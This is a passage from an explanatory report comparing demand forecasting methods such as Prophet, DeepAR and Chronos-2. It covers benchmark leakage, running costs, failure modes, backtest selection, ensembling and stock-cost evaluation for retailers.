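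### Could the models have trained on the test data?

A benchmark score means little if the model was trained on the test data. This leakage is harder to rule out for pretrained models than for a model that a company trains itself, because many benchmark series have been public for years. GIFT-Eval provides a training collection that doesn't overlap with its test data, but developers can train on other data too.

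The best evidence on leakage for Chronos-2 comes from a version that Ansari and colleagues trained only on artificial series, which can't contain test data. Its quantile score on fev-bench was 44.9, compared with 46.9 for the normal model at the same stage of training and 29.1 for DeepAR. Direct leakage therefore can't explain most of Chronos-2's lead over DeepAR. The version trained only on real data scored lower, at 41.9, because it had no examples of how covariates work.

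That test applies only to Chronos-2. TimesFM or Timestral could have had M5 or Favorita in their training data, since both datasets are well known. But leakage would have inflated their scores, so it can't explain why they forecast less accurately than LightGBM on M5.

Leakage can also be indirect. If a network was trained on web visits from the same Christmas for which it has to forecast a shop's sales, it has some information about that Christmas, even if the shop's sales were not in its training data. Developers may also choose a model's design partly by its benchmark scores. A retailer can avoid all of these problems by testing a model on sales recorded after the model's release.

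### Zero-shot use, fine-tuning and training from scratch

The clearest comparison of the three comes from forecasting river flow. Ansari and colleagues forecast a year of daily flow at 1,582 places in Germany using rainfall, temperature and sunlight. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the average flow scores 0.

| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past flow only | 0.15 |
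| Chronos-2 with weather, zero-shot | 0.68 |
| LSTM networks trained on all the rivers | 0.90 |
| Chronos-2 with weather, fine-tuned | About the same as the LSTMs |

The LSTM networks, which are global models like DeepAR, were trained on the river data and clearly beat zero-shot Chronos-2. They also received fixed facts such as soil type and elevation. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on the same rivers for 10,000 steps closed the gap without those facts.

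Each river had 30 years of daily data, however, or about 11,000 values. A product with two years of daily sales has only 730, so a retailer would have much less data per series for fine-tuning. Local training also doesn't always improve accuracy. When the same team forecast carbon and heat exchange at 65 measuring sites, zero-shot Chronos-2 was more accurate than XGBoost, whether XGBoost was trained on all the sites together or on each one separately.

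*Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) also uses fine-tuning to adapt a pretrained transformer to the M5 data. A model fine-tuned on a whole catalogue is a global model of that catalogue, but its training starts from weights learned on other data rather than random weights.

### Does the original choice still matter in 2026?

The number of products a company has matters less. A bakery with 20 products previously had to choose between per-series methods and a small pooled model. It can now use a network that others have trained on millions of series, even to forecast a single product. On the general benchmarks, such networks beat per-series statistical methods by a clear margin. Prophet's main advantage over DeepAR is that it needs no data from other products, but a company using one of these pretrained networks doesn't need to supply that data either.

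A large retailer now chooses between a global model trained on its own catalogue and one trained on other organisations' data, rather than between global and per-series models. A model trained on the retailer's own records can learn how customers responded to thousands of past promotions, how new products in each category usually sell at first, and which brands sell together. Chronos-2 receives that information only if it is in the histories and covariates supplied with each forecast. The retail tests favour a well-tuned model trained on the company's own sales, although none of them includes Chronos-2.

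Trying both takes little extra work. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* lists DeepAR, exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Croston's method and Chronos-2 in one free library, but it does not list Prophet. Since June 2026, users have been able to run Chronos-2 on AWS with three lines of code, according to Amazon's download page, *Chronos-2*.

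## How can a company choose between the methods, or combine them?

Free software now makes it easy to run several of these methods side by side, but the company still has to pay for the computing, notice when forecasts go wrong and decide which forecast to use for each order.

### What each method costs to run

The most detailed running times for DeepAR come from its original tests in 2017. Salinas and colleagues ran the car parts dataset on a laptop and the other datasets on a cloud machine with four processor cores and one graphics processor. Current hardware would be faster.

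| Data | Series | Training windows | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, monthly | 1,046 | 35,000 | 5 minutes |
| Electricity, hourly | 370 | 500,000 | 7 hours |
| Amazon products, weekly | 39,700 | 2 million | 3 hours |
| Amazon products, weekly | 534,884 | 2 million | 10 hours |

The number of series affects running time less than one might expect. The 370 electricity series took longer than the 39,700 products, probably because their windows were longer and the software processed fewer of them at a time. The two Amazon datasets used the same number of training windows, so most of the extra seven hours was probably spent producing the forecasts.

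Prophet's running time grows in proportion to the number of products. Taylor and Letham gave one second per series as an upper limit, and at that speed 534,884 products would take about six days on one processor core. At the 11 seconds per fit that Miguel measured on daily sales, they would take 68 days. But each fit is independent, so a company could spread the work over 100 cores and finish in 1.5 to 16 hours without a graphics processor.

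CNN-QR is faster than DeepAR+. Hoffmann (2023) timed both at Amazon with default settings in *Impact of HPO on AutoML Forecasting Ensembles*, and DeepAR+ took 62% longer on average over four datasets. Both are slow even with a small catalogue. On 54 daily sales series, CNN-QR took 36 minutes and DeepAR+ took 40.

Computing is cheap for all but the largest retailers. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) estimates the cost for a retailer the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 shops, or a billion series. At $3.50 an hour for a cloud machine, a year of daily forecasts with weekly retraining would cost about $750,000, averaged over several global models. At the same cost per series, a chain with 100,000 series would pay about $75.

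Retraining monthly instead of weekly reduced the cost by almost 75% for linear and tree-based models, but sometimes by less than 30% for deep networks. Going a year without retraining reduced accuracy only slightly, as it did for the averaged forecasts described earlier. Most single models' errors rose by less than 5%, and their quantile losses by up to about 6%.

When the company adds a product, it has to fit a new Prophet model for that product. A global network can forecast the product without retraining, unless its inputs include a category or product identity that was missing from the training data.

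### How failures spread

A global model has one set of weights, so a failed training run spoils the forecasts for every product, while a failed Prophet fit affects only one. The larger failure is easier to notice, because somebody will probably ask why the forecast for the whole chain halved overnight. If Prophet fails on 0.5% of 100,000 series, the chain has 500 bad forecasts that may go unnoticed until the shelves are empty or the stockroom is full. A company can guard against a failed training run by keeping the previous weights and comparing new forecasts with last week's before using them. It needs automatic limits for each product to catch failed Prophet fits.

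Retraining can also change forecasts at random. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes how Amazon used DeepAR to forecast staff attendance at its warehouses. Weekly retraining reduced the error by 3.9%, but random differences between training runs also changed the forecasts. Averaging the weights of several of the best versions of the network reduced the spread of forecasts over ten runs by 42%.

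Bad data can harm a forecast more than a bad model does. When one warehouse closed for a week, its attendance was recorded as zero, and DeepAR's mean absolute error for that warehouse was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team added a filter that compares each new value with last week's forecast and marks it as missing if the gap is too large. With the filter, the error was 0.04. The filter can't distinguish a one-off event from a lasting change, so the team has to treat a long run of unusual values as real. In a shop, such a filter could remove the first weeks of a real jump in demand.

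### What a planner can explain or change

Prophet's forecast for the biscuits was the sum of 112 packs from the trend, 30 for December and 15 for the promotion. A planner who knows that this promotion will be bigger than usual can replace the 15 with 25. DeepAR gives only the total and its distribution. The planner can run the network with and without the promotion to see how much the promotion adds, but has to make any correction to the final forecast.

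Such corrections may not improve accuracy. In Amazon's attendance system, automatic forecasts were 0.18% more accurate than forecasts that staff could override. The difference is very small, but the automatic version freed the planners for other work. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues add that experts did better than automated systems when COVID-19 made past data a poor guide.

### Assigning a method by rule

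The simplest way to combine the methods is to choose one for each product based on how long its sales history is and how often it sells, as the Bosnian team proposed.

Forecasters often group products by two measures. One is the average interval between periods with sales, with a boundary at 1.32, or sales in about 76% of periods. The other is the variability of the amounts sold (their variance divided by the square of their mean), with a boundary at 0.49. Sales of 2, 2 and 8 units have a variability of 0.5, just above the boundary.

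Little evidence supports finer rules. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 methods, including Prophet and DeepAR, on spare parts divided into 31 groups by demand pattern. The methods differed overall, but the statistical test found no significant difference among the 20 with the best average ranks. A company with less data is unlikely to find the right method for each of 31 groups, but it might for two or three.

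A fixed boundary also makes forecasts jump when a product crosses it. If a product reaches 24 months of sales and moves from a network that forecasts 80 units to Prophet, which forecasts 110, the order rises by 30 units even though customers' buying hasn't changed. Shifting the weight from one forecast to the other over several months avoids the jump.

### Picking a winner for each item

A company can instead backtest every method on every product and use the one with the lowest error. With only six to 12 monthly steps, the winner may just have been lucky. Suppose these are the errors for one product, in units:

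| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 12 | 8 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 6 | 96 |
| DeepAR | 18 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 93 |

DeepAR wins on total error, although Prophet was more accurate in five of the six months.

More months help only slowly. Say one method's true average error is 20 units a month and the other's is 22, and the difference between their errors varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 12. If the months are independent and the differences roughly normal, the chance of picking the worse method is:

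| Months in the backtest | Chance of picking the worse method |
|---|---|
| 6 | 34% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 24 | 21% |
| 60 | 10% |

The winning method's score also tends to understate its future error. If three methods all have a true WAPE of 30%, and chance moves each six-month score by about 5 points, the lowest of the three scores will average about 26%, but the winner's error the next year will still average 30%.

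Even when a company doesn't choose the best method, the one it chooses is often nearly as accurate. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) tested several kinds of backtest on 3,111 series. Choosing by backtest seldom gave the best model, though it did better than choosing at random, and the average loss of accuracy was only 0.28% to 0.58%.

Before using a different method for each product, a company can pick the most accurate method for each one in one half-year and score those picks on the next. If they do no better than using the overall winner for every product, the differences in which method did best were mostly luck. Picking one method for a whole group of products is safer, because random errors partly cancel out.

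### Averaging and stacking

If one method forecasts 110 units, another forecasts 84 and the shop sells 100, the average of 97 is closer than either forecast. Averaging works best when the methods make different mistakes, as per-series and global models often do. A mixture of these two types did well in the earlier tests of grouped models.

Stacking learns the weights from data. The software holds back the last few forecast periods, trains each method on the earlier sales and forecasts the periods it held back. It then finds the weights that would have given the combined forecast the lowest loss over those periods, and retrains every method on all the data. The software has to fit the weights on periods the methods haven't seen, because otherwise a method that had memorised past sales would get nearly all the weight.

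Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, compared 33 ways to combine 11 methods on 50 datasets. The methods included DeepAR, exponential smoothing and boosted trees, but not Prophet or a CNN-based quantile forecaster. The table shows average quantile loss relative to the median of the 11 forecasts, and the typical extra training time:

| Combination | Relative loss | Extra time |
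|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 1.000 | 1 second |
| Best model in the backtest | 1.001 | 2 seconds |
| Weights based on backtest scores | 0.963 | 2 seconds |
| Fitted linear weights | 0.947 | 11 seconds |
| Nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 27 seconds |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 12 minutes |

Picking the backtest winner did no better than taking the median, while fitted weights reduced the loss by about 5%. Multi-layer stacking, which combines several stacked forecasts with a further set of weights, was hardly more accurate on average and took far longer, though it came first on 20 datasets. Bosch and colleagues left out series shorter than eight times the forecast horizon, which is two years of sales for a 13-week forecast, so the results don't apply to new products.

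The bigger drawback of combining methods is having to train all of them. On M5, Zanotti found that averaging the two most accurate global models took almost four times as long as XGBoost alone and was no more accurate for single-number forecasts. On the VN1 data, averaging two models reduced the error by 5% compared with the best single model but made the quantile forecasts slightly worse. These averages combined the models that had done best on the test data, and a company couldn't have known in advance which models those would be.

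### Tuning the networks in an ensemble

Hoffmann's main experiment combined the same six methods as Amazon Forecast to test whether tuning DeepAR and the CNN-based forecaster first would improve the combined forecast. For each series, the software averaged the forecasts from either the methods that had done best on that series or those that had done best overall.

The data were daily COVID-19 deaths, hourly solar power, hourly electricity use and the 54 daily sales series. Hoffmann tried between five and 50 settings per network and repeated each experiment three times on every dataset. Hyperband, a search method that starts with many random settings and stops the worst ones early, gave the best result. With 30 settings, it reduced average quantile loss by 9.9% but increased running time by 65.8%. The tuned ensemble's loss was 3.5% lower than Amazon Forecast's.

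The raw results are less impressive. About 96% of the improvement came from the solar data, and much of that from one of the three runs. Without that run, the loss on the solar data would have fallen by only 2%. When 40 settings were tried instead of 30, the average loss was 13% higher than with no tuning, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

The gain almost disappears on the sales data:

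| Method | Quantile loss, default settings | Quantile loss, tuned networks |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-QR alone | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| DeepAR+ alone | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| All six methods combined | 0.075 | 0.074 |

DeepAR+ alone beat the combination even without tuning. The scores for single networks come from one run each, so the gap is uncertain. But Hoffmann scored the ensemble on the same period he had used to choose its weights, which should have made it look better than it was. For these sales, tuning one good network gave better forecasts than combining it with five other methods.

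### A fair test on a company's own catalogue

The following test avoids the main weaknesses of the Bosnian comparison, which had no simple baseline and used analyst-chosen settings only for Prophet.

A company with four years of weekly sales can fit and tune every method on the first two and a half years, use the next six months to choose between them or fit stacking weights, and score the results once on the final year. Testing on a full year keeps a single season from deciding the outcome. For each forecast date, the methods should receive only the prices and promotions that planners knew at the time.

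Besides Prophet, DeepAR and a CNN-based forecaster, the test should include a forecast that repeats last year's sales, exponential smoothing, LightGBM trained on all products, and a pretrained model. Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, such as 30, and about the same amount of staff time. The company should also train the networks several times with different random starting weights.

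The company should report results separately for products with under one year, one to two years and over two years of sales, and split each group into products that sell in more than 76% of weeks and those that sell in fewer. If a method crashes on some products, the company should count those failures in the test, as Chin and colleagues did. Replacing the missing forecasts with a baseline's without saying so would hide the failures.

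WAPE alone can pick the wrong method. Suppose a fresh product sells 8, 12, 10, 9 and 21 units in five weeks, each missed sale costs $9 and each leftover unit costs $1:

| | Median forecast | Weekly stock (90% quantile) | WAPE | Stock cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 13 | 27% | $85 |
| Method B | 12 | 18 | 30% | $60 |

Method A has the better WAPE, but its stock falls eight units short of demand in the last week, which costs $72. Its quantile loss at 90% is 8.5, compared with 6.0 for the other method, and each loss is a tenth of that method's stock cost. Quantile loss matches stock cost in this way only when each week's stock is separate. If unsold stock can be sold in later weeks and deliveries take weeks, the company has to simulate its stock to compare costs.

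The simulation should apply the same ordering rule to every method. For example, each week it could order enough to raise the stock, including deliveries on the way, to the method's 90% quantile forecast of demand until the next order arrives. It would then subtract actual sales and add up the costs of shortages and leftovers. Weeks when the shop ran out of stock need special care, because they make low forecasts look good.

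### Do better scores lower the cost of stock?

For spare parts, more accurate forecasting methods tended to give worse service. Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every item was in stock. The correlation between the methods' accuracy and service ranks was −0.555. Sales were zero in 70% of months, so low forecasts often scored well but left too little stock. When the team corrected Chronos-2's scaling without retraining the model, the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%.

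These results measure service, which a company can improve just by holding more stock. They also depend on a formula that sets stock from an average and a standard deviation, so the test doesn't use the full distribution that DeepAR can provide.

Retail sales have fewer zeros, and the evidence for accurate models is stronger there. Chin and colleagues cite earlier work on the M5 data that found a weak positive link between accuracy and stock performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulated stock for some of Walmart's food sales in California. Machine-learning models, especially deep networks, led to lower stock costs and better service than ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a naive forecast. The study didn't include Prophet or DeepAR.

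To check whether a method gives better service only because it leads to larger orders, a company can adjust each method's target quantile until all of them result in the same average stock value, and then compare how many sales are missed with each.
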